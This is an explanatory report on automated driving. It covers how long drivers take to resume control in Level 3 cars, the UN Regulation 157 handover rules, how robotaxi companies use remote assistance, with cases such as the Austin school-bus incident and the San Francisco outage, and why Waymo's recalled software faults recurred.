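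share = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the takeover time.

This example uses a mean of 2.72 seconds and assumes a standard deviation of 1.36 seconds, half the mean, as is typical in the experiments Liang and colleagues tabulate. That makes μ about 0.889 and σ about 0.472. The last column assumes a stationary obstacle at the end of the budget and a driver who brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

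| Time budget | Distance at 130 km/h | Drivers with no input by the end | Drivers who start too late to stop |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.72 s | 98 m | 41% | nearly all |
| 5 s | 181 m | 6% | 50% |
| 7 s | 253 m | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 0.14% | 0.9% |

Even when given 10 seconds, about one driver in 720 has still done nothing when the time runs out. If Level 3 cars issued a million requests a year, that would be about 1,400 drivers. A designer who assumed a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would expect roughly one driver in 20 million to take that long. Designers therefore cannot use the mean and standard deviation alone to work out how many drivers will need more time than the car allows.

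Whether drivers can take over in time also depends on what they are doing when the car asks. Li and colleagues (2018) measured mean takeover times for drivers who had been reading, and found 3.61 seconds for younger drivers and 4.33 seconds for older ones. If we fit the same type of curve to these means and their standard deviations, 0.8% of younger drivers and 1.2% of older ones would take longer than 10 seconds, which is six to nine times the share in the table.

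These percentages are illustrative because they assume that the log-normal curve Zhang and colleagues fitted to the spread of study means also applies to individual drivers. The researchers warn against using their data to set a safe time budget, because the data don't capture the extreme cases that lead to crashes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

### Would more warning help?

Drivers generally take over more smoothly when they have more warning, but Liang and colleagues argue that asking earlier helps only up to a point. They propose an inverted U, in which the outcome improves as the warning time grows past the time the driver needs to take over, then slowly gets worse.

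One reason for the decline is that drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. At 130 km/h, a car that gives 30 seconds' notice has to ask more than a kilometre before the problem. A slow lorry or a patch of heavy rain may have gone by the time the car gets there. After a few unnecessary requests, a driver who is reading might finish the page before responding to the next one. Customers also pay for the car to drive itself, and early requests reduce the time it does so.

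Little evidence supports this decline. Liang and colleagues propose the curve for others to test, and expect safety to stay high after the peak while comfort and efficiency fall. Preferences also differ, and in one experiment they cite, older people preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one.

The researchers' solution is an adaptive budget:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for error in the prediction. A driver playing a game in heavy traffic might get a longer time budget than one watching the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds from ten studies that recommended a time budget. They suggest the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

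That estimate is weaker than it looks, because the average buffer partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. In several, the researchers compared only two budgets, such as 4 and 7 seconds, and recommended the longer.

An adaptive system also has to predict how a particular driver will respond, using cameras that can fail in poor light or when something blocks their view. If it underestimates the takeover time, the slowest drivers have the least time to spare. Zhang and colleagues recommend the simpler measure of banning handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent and letting drivers use a mounted display instead. They also want drivers to practise taking over.

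Neither approach helps if the car's sensors can't detect obstacles far enough ahead. If they reliably detect an obstacle at 250 metres, the car can give at most 7 seconds' warning at 130 km/h, or 15 seconds at 60 km/h. Driving more slowly is the most dependable way to give the driver more time, which helps explain why the first Level 3 systems worked only in traffic jams.

### What the car must do if nobody responds

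The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what happens when a driver does not take back control in time. It covers automated lane-keeping systems on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane. A later version allows 130 km/h and lane changes.

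The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For a car travelling at 130 km/h, the sequence is:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---:|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops films and other activities on its built-in screens |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning more insistent, and includes vibration |
| 10 s or later | Switches on the hazard lights and starts to stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s² |
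| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill, if it started at 10 s and braked at that limit |

The car would travel about 520 metres in those 19 seconds. For an event known in advance, such as its motorway exit, the car has to make the request early enough to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it has to make the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately.

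The 10 seconds differ from the time budgets in the experiments because the car keeps driving throughout and must brake as hard as necessary, or swerve, if a collision is imminent. A driver who doesn't respond should therefore end up in a stopped car instead of a crash. This protects the slowest drivers much better than any fixed time budget, provided the car has recognised the hazard and can still brake. But the stopped car can endanger other traffic, especially if it can't change lanes by itself and so stops in its own lane.

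The car also has to check that somebody is available to take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It monitors signs such as blinking, eye closure and deliberate movement, and must have detected at least two signs in the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise it gives a warning, followed by a takeover request within 15 seconds if the driver doesn't react. If a driver fell asleep at 130 km/h, the car might travel for about 45 seconds before making the request and another 19 before stopping.

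The rule is weakest at the moment of handover. After the car asks the driver to take over, the system can switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead. The car can check where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver has understood the traffic. A driver could meet these conditions after two seconds, long before drivers' steering settled in the Leeds experiment. The regulation does let the car reduce its steering support gradually, and it requires emergency braking to stay available.

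### What the makers did

Waymo decided against handovers before any carmaker sold a Level 3 car. In 2012, when it was still Google's self-driving project, it lent employees prototypes that drove themselves on motorways. The employees had promised to watch the road, but cameras recorded them using phones and putting on make-up, and one fell asleep. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The company abandoned the feature and set out to build a car that never needs its passenger to drive.

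The decision was reasonable, but the trial was limited evidence against Level 3. Google never published how many employees misbehaved or how well they took back control. The employees were supposed to be supervising, so the trial was closer to Level 2. A car that met the UN regulation would have detected the sleeping driver and stopped.

Honda was the first company to offer an approved Level 3 car to the public. In 2021 it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a system for motorway traffic jams at up to 50 km/h, but it has since stopped making the Legend. Mercedes followed in Germany with Drive Pilot, whose maximum speed rose from 60 to 95 km/h in 2025, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3. Both companies have since dropped Level 3 from their flagships.

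China's industry ministry, by contrast, approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. The Changan could drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the Arcfox on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. The approvals covered trials by named operators on specified roads, so they did not make Level 3 available to ordinary buyers.

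### Is Level 3 worth having?

The best argument for Level 3 is that it gives the driver a more realistic job than Level 2. People are poor at watching for rare errors, but nearly everyone can respond to an alarm eventually. The drivers of the two Fords in the fatal BlueCruise crashes had to notice a stationary vehicle without any warning. A car that meets the UN regulation must detect such a vehicle and brake for it, even if the driver doesn't look up.

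The case for relying on a driver to take back control is strongest in slow traffic. A car at 60 km/h has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 130 km/h, and other drivers expect cars to stop in a jam. The car can also wait longer for its driver to respond. But a system that works only in jams on dry motorways saves most people little time, which may be why few wanted to pay for it.

Level 3 would be much more useful at higher speeds, but the handover becomes harder. If the car can always reach a safe stop without help, it no longer needs the driver for safety and is close to Level 4. If it can't, it depends on even the slowest drivers responding in time. A handover before a motorway exit falls between these cases, because the car can ask minutes ahead, wait until the driver is ready, and stop if nobody takes over.

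Supporters also see Level 3 as a step towards fully automated driving. RDW goes further and states that automated driving systems cannot exist without automated lane keeping of this kind. That is wrong as a claim about engineering, because Waymo reached driverless service without ever selling a car that hands control back to its owner. It may be a fair description of European regulation, since Regulation 157 was the first international rule for such systems.

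The evidence so far supports Level 3 at low speeds and for handovers that the car can plan well ahead, but not expecting a driver who is reading to deal with a sudden hazard at 130 km/h. Carmakers could strengthen the case by publishing how long their customers took to respond to takeover requests and how many requests nobody answered.

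## What can remote staff do for a car with no driver?

A Level 4 car has nobody inside to take back control, but it still meets situations its software can't resolve, so the companies running these cars employ remote staff to help. Most only advise the car (remote assistance), but some can take over its controls (remote driving).

Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay than remote advice is. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to reach a remote driver, who needs 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second to get back. At 40 mph, the car travels about 36 metres in those two seconds before it starts to brake. At 10 mph, it travels about 9 metres. Someone advising a stationary car on which lane to use can take longer without adding much danger, as long as the car keeps monitoring the road.

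### One request, from the car to the agent and back

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Motional's reply describes a typical request. A robotaxi reaches a pick-up area with unfamiliar traffic controls, stops, and sends an agent in Las Vegas a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again just before it moves, and stays where it is if something is in the way. If advice doesn't solve the problem, Motional may send staff to the car.

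Each request from a Waymo car goes to an available agent with the right certification, rather than to someone watching that particular car. The agent usually answers within seconds and is then free to take other requests. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in the company's reply that cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers.

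This spares the agents from watching an uneventful road for hours, which people do badly. But an agent comes to each scene without having seen what led up to it, like a Level 3 driver looking up from a book. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage them to answer before they understand the scene.

Remote staff can also do more than advise. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside a car's pre-approved driving behaviour. The car still has to validate the manoeuvre, but would not attempt it without the agent's permission.

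Of the seven companies, only Tesla acknowledged using remote driving. Its staff can take direct control as a last resort once a car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that lets specialists prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, though it comes close. McNamara wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training.

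### What the companies disclosed and withheld

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines. Its US staff handle collisions and other complex events. McNamara said the ratio of cars to agents was confidential, but he also gave a fleet size of over 3,000, which works out to about 43 cars per agent. When some cars are parked, each agent has fewer cars on the road.

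*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, also gives one-way delays in sending information between car and agent. May Mobility's is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds and Nuro's is 200. Waymo's is 150 for domestic agents and 250 for overseas ones. Motional's is 300 from car to agent but only 80 in the other direction. The longest delays are 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, which matters more for Tesla because its staff can drive the cars.

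Markey's office regards the longer delays as a serious risk, citing research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The extra 100 milliseconds to Waymo's overseas agents is a small part of an exchange that takes seconds, and a car at 25 mph covers only about 1.1 metres in those 100 milliseconds. Waymo has the better argument on delay, provided its cars can avoid collisions without help. Driving licences are a more reasonable concern. Waymo's overseas agents need a Philippine licence rather than a US one, although the company trains them in local US road rules.

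All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Several called the figures commercially sensitive. May Mobility added that its rate changes quickly and that companies don't measure it in a standard way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the frequency varies, but a truck can reach a safe stop even if nobody answers.

McNamara objected that the number of requests reveals little about how well a car drives. This is partly right, because a cautious car may send many requests it doesn't need. Disengagement counts mislead for the same reason. But Markey had also asked how often human input changed the car's plan, which is a more useful number, and the companies withheld that too. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these percentages don't show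 how many requests there are.

Outsiders can't work out how often remote staff help from Waymo's staffing either. Its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If 70 agents each answered a request every 30 seconds without a break, they could help once every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be lower, but the published figures don't show by how much.

### The school bus in Austin

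NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out.

An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus facing the other way. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed on its right while it waited for an answer. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

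The NTSB has not determined a probable cause or said what the agent could see. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months. A passing car may have hidden the stop arms, the images may have shown the warning lights between flashes, or the agent may have made a mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so the longer delay to Waymo's overseas centres can't explain the error.

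The wording made an error harder to notice because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "no" could apply to either one, and it didn't show whether the agent had a clear view. Asking separately whether the agent could see the stop arms might have exposed a blocked view.

A wrong "Yes" delays an empty car for a minute, but a wrong "No" can send it towards a child crossing the road. Waymo could therefore require stronger evidence for "No", such as a second agent's agreement. That would help less if both agents saw the same obstructed picture, just as a second sensor adds little protection when rain affects both sensors.

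All seven companies told Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous advice, but his office argues that events in Austin cast doubt on this. The promise is more believable when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. But if the car requests help with a bus's signals, it may be unable to interpret them reliably, which leaves it little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. Its collision checks may not help either, because the lane ahead can be clear until a child runs into it.

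The car could still give some weight to its own judgment. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time, whatever the right answer is. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. That is far too high to drive past a bus loading children, so the car should stay where it is and ask again. These figures are invented, and the NTSB has not published the car's own estimate.

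Remote assistance made this encounter worse, because the car had already stopped correctly. But it doesn't explain all of the school-bus problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over the problem in November.

### When many cars ask at once

A shortage of remote agents can stop much of a fleet, while a wrong answer from an agent affects one car at a time. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to plan their staffing, and *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies it to driverless cars.

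Take an invented fleet of 600 cars, each of which requests help once per hour of driving and waits for the answer. Eight agents are on duty, and each answer takes 30 seconds on average. Requests arrive at about 10 a minute and each occupies an agent for half a minute, so an average of A = 5 agents are busy. The chance P that a new request finds all eight busy is

P = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A⁷/7! + X)

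where

X = (A⁸/8!) × 8/(8 − A)

With A = 5, X is about 25.8 and the other terms in the denominator add up to about 128.6, so P is about 17%. The cars that have to wait are delayed by an extra 10 seconds on average, which is hardly noticeable.

The next table shows what happens if the same cars need help more often. It takes into account that a waiting car sends no new requests.

| Requests per car per hour of driving | Average time to get an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
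|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 32 seconds | 5 |
| 1.5 | 57 seconds | 14 |
| 2 | 7.5 minutes | 120 |
| 10 | 31.5 minutes | 504 |

Eight agents can answer 16 requests a minute. At two requests per car per hour, double the normal rate, 600 moving cars would send 20 a minute, so the queue would grow until only 480 cars were still moving. If the request rate rises to one and a half times normal, each car waits 25 seconds longer for an answer, but a further rise to double the normal rate adds another six and a half minutes. A manager who saw no trouble after the first increase could easily underestimate the effect of the second.

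The formula also assumes that cars request help independently of one another, which is wrong when a power cut or flood affects them all. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies how to staff a remote support centre for driverless cars, weighing the number of agents against the reliability of the service and the safety of the cars. The work's later title, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, refers to this problem of many requests arriving together.

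Goodall estimates that if every car in the United States were automated and needed five minutes of help per 397 hours of driving, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support them all. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment. If all of those needed a remote driver at once, those 19,000 operators could serve only about one in eight.

Hiring enough people for the busiest hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. A company can instead take cars off the road when agents are too busy, as Zoox told Markey it does. It can also let cars act without waiting for an agent's answer, if it has good evidence that they can do so safely.

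### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

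Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Some signals were out by noon, but the company saw no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests from the cars rose well above normal and agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

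The queueing example would predict this pattern of hours of normal service followed by a sudden backlog, although the traffic may also have got worse during the afternoon. Waymo has not published the number of requests, so nobody outside the company can check how far demand exceeded what its staff could handle. The delay also caused further delay. Stanford CIS observed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so agents who treated each car separately might not have been able to clear them.

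Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, a number it had at first withheld as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars, since there were 829 cars in the area, with an average of about two stops each.

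According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders, which the city uses to get stalled cars moved, 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline.

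In a letter two months later, McNamara emphasised that Waymo's cars keep control while they wait for advice and usually resolve the problem themselves. That may be true on an ordinary day. At the dark junctions, though, a car could avoid a collision without an agent's help but needed it to continue.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. The company can also mark a whole area as blacked out. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

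This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check Waymo introduced as a precaution. Even if all 7,000 crossings were faultless, they would show with 95% confidence only that errors happen less than once in about 2,300 crossings, and agents had confirmed some of the 7,000. The area marking is also specific to power cuts. An earthquake or a flood could produce a different surge of requests, so limiting fleet size and testing the hotline under load would give broader protection. Missy Cummings, who studies automated vehicles at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

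### When stopping is dangerous

The risk may still be unacceptable after a car has stopped in a minimal risk condition. *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines what should happen to the car next.

The danger depends largely on where the car stops. A driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop. At 25 mph, 26 metres is enough. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes involved vehicles stopped in a motorway lane. A hard shoulder is usually safer. A car stopped on a city street is less likely to surprise anyone, but it can still block an ambulance. A safe place can also become dangerous as traffic changes.

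Moving a stopped car is also risky. Kröger and Brettin describe a remote operator trying to get a faulty car from a motorway lane to the shoulder. The connection could drop halfway, the fault could make the car swerve into the next lane, and other drivers might not expect it to move. After a collision, someone may be under the car, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks, relying mainly on information from the faulty car.

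If whatever stopped the car has passed, such as heavy rain, the car can check itself and rejoin traffic, with an agent's approval where the rules require it. If the car is only partly disabled, an agent may suggest a slow route to a safer place. Otherwise, a remote driver may be able to move it a short distance, or a crew must drive or tow it away. Gridlock may delay the crew, and San Francisco officials objected that emergency workers should not have to move Waymo's cars for it.

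European rules forbid a fully automated car to leave its minimal risk condition until the car or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found that the rules and standards barely cover how to move a car whose fault remains. They listed nearly 30 reasons a car might have to stop and worked through five with small groups of experts. Their work shows how complicated the decisions can be, but not how often each problem occurs. Their analysis also covers privately used cars, while a robotaxi company may have many cars to move at once.

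A car may need to stay off a road where an emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can drive there well. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company should have fewer cars on the road if its agents and recovery crews are too busy to move a stranded car promptly.

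## Why did some faults return after they were declared fixed?

Engineers can usually correct a fault in a driverless car's software with an update that reaches the whole fleet within weeks. If the fault is a safety defect, US law also requires the company to file a recall with NHTSA, even though no car has to visit a workshop. Waymo filed recalls after its cars passed stopped school buses in 2025 and after they drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. Both kinds of incident happened again after the updates.

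### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

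Waymo's engineers found a cause that month. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

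Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December. It linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

The Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, and *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that five of them came in November, after Waymo had issued an update. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported a 20th citation in Austin after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, and six cases in Atlanta. In one Austin incident, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road,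 according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

Two more incidents followed in Austin in January 2026. On 12 January, a car stopped correctly but then drove on after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The second incident, two days later, involved a Waymo car and a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had corrected every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters.

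That reply is some evidence of improvement, but a car gets a citation only if someone catches it. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on witnesses. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Freeway construction zones

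Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. The problem returned on 18 May, before Waymo had filed a recall, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction.

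Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall, filed in June, covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

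On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed part of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May.

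Waymo responded that the incursions on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in every market. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description understates the problem, because there were at least 16 incursions in seven months, most of them by several cars on the same day.

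Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one concerns closed freeway lanes and that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand at intersections. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November. Both recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

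### How a corrected fault comes back

Waymo estimated in both filings that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Because the cars share the same software, they tend to make the same mistakes, which helps explain how seven of them could enter construction lanes on one day. Shared software also helped Waymo update 3,067 cars in 12 days, but an update that introduces a new fault can spread just as quickly.

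A correction may also remove only one of several causes. By 5 December, the Austin and Atlanta school districts had together counted 26 violations, while Waymo had linked only 12 citations to its software fault. Not every violation leads to a citation, but some of the other violations may have had a different cause, as the one on 12 January did. If four causes each produced a quarter of violations and engineers had found only one, their correction could pass every test based on the incidents they understood and still prevent only a quarter of future violations.

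The construction-zone incidents fit this pattern. The cars in Phoenix failed to obey signs at closed ramps, while the cars in the Bay Area drove between cones from the next lane. Keeping cars off closed ramps would not stop a car already on the freeway from driving between the cones.

Changing one behaviour can also disrupt another. Waymo's software had included a feature for making way for buses for some time, and Waymo says it caused trouble around school buses only after engineers changed the prediction method. Testing each behaviour separately might not reveal such a conflict. A car with 50 behaviours has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs that could conflict, and many more combinations of three or more.

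The correction for construction zones could prevent one kind of crash but cause another. A car that slows down whenever it might be in a construction zone will sometimes slow down for cones that don't affect its lane, and on a fast freeway the driver behind may not expect that. Engineers therefore need to count unnecessary slowdowns as well as incursions.

Koopman argues that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, they undermine the claim that many safe miles prove the cars safe, because the cars drove those miles with different software. Waymo's own account supports him. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the release that caused the fault was dated August. The earlier miles were good evidence about collisions in general, but not about how the new release would behave around school buses.

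Finally, a growing fleet encounters rare situations more often. Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and autumn 2026, from two million miles to over four million. If a correction halves the rate of a fault per mile while the mileage doubles, the public sees as many incidents as before. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, although its crash rate per mile was falling. Expansion also brings new situations. Waymo's cars could not have driven passengers into freeway construction zones before the company offered freeway rides.

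### How many encounters show that a fix works?

Most school-bus incidents came after the remedy, so the problem continued, but the update may still have reduced the number of incidents per mile. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it. At two million miles a week, that is 18 million miles. The following year had perhaps 36 school weeks. At an average of three million miles a week, the fleet would have driven 108 million miles in them, or six times as far.

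If the update had made no difference, about six in seven incidents would therefore have come after it. If only 60% came after it, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 75%. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo has given the exact share of incidents that followed the update, and miles are only a rough substitute for the number of school buses the cars met.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. That figure would help settle whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than human drivers at school buses. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse, while by his account Waymo said it had been better all along. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January.

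Suppose the fault occurred once in every 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, and Waymo wants to show with 95% confidence that it is now at least ten times rarer. The formula for miles without a death works here too, with encounters in place of miles:

n = −ln(0.05) / (1/10,000) ≈ 30,000

So to pass this test, the cars would have to meet about 30,000 stopped school buses without a violation, or about 47,000 with one violation. To show only that the fault had become rarer than before, they would have to meet 3,000 without a violation.

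If the update made the fault exactly ten times rarer, the cars would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 30,000 encounters without a violation. For an 80% chance, the true rate would have to be about one in 134,000 encounters, or 134 times rarer than before. A company that expects a modest improvement should plan a test with more encounters and allow for a few violations.

A large fleet could collect this evidence quickly. If 3,000 cars each met a stopped school bus every second school day, they would have 30,000 encounters in 20 school days. At the same rate, 200 cars in one city would need 300 school days, well over a school year. Waymo would have to combine results from several cities and avoid changing the relevant software while collecting them.

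The encounters also have to include difficult ones. If one in 50 involves a car coming out of a side street, as in Atlanta, 30,000 encounters would include only 600 of these. No failures in those 600 would show only that the failure rate there was below one in 200. Staged tests and simulation can add more of these encounters. Somebody also has to check the count independently, because a car that fails to recognise a school bus may not record that it met one. Cameras on the buses can help because they don't rely on the car's software.

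Waymo wrote that it had validated its school-bus correction before installing it, but the filing doesn't include the number of encounters tested or the failure rate the tests could have detected. Recall filings would be much more informative if companies had to include both numbers.

### Restrictions while the evidence is missing

A company can keep its cars out of the situation where a fault occurred until it can show that the correction works. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company considered its recent corrections sufficient, though the last cars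 had received the update less than three weeks earlier.

Waymo has a safety argument for staying on the road, because some of its riders would otherwise travel with human drivers. By the company's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. Suppose Waymo drove 200,000 miles a week in Austin and the district wanted it off the road for four hours each school day. Those 20 hours are about 12% of the week, so a ten-week suspension would remove roughly 240,000 miles. If human drivers covered all those miles, they would cause less than one extra injury crash.

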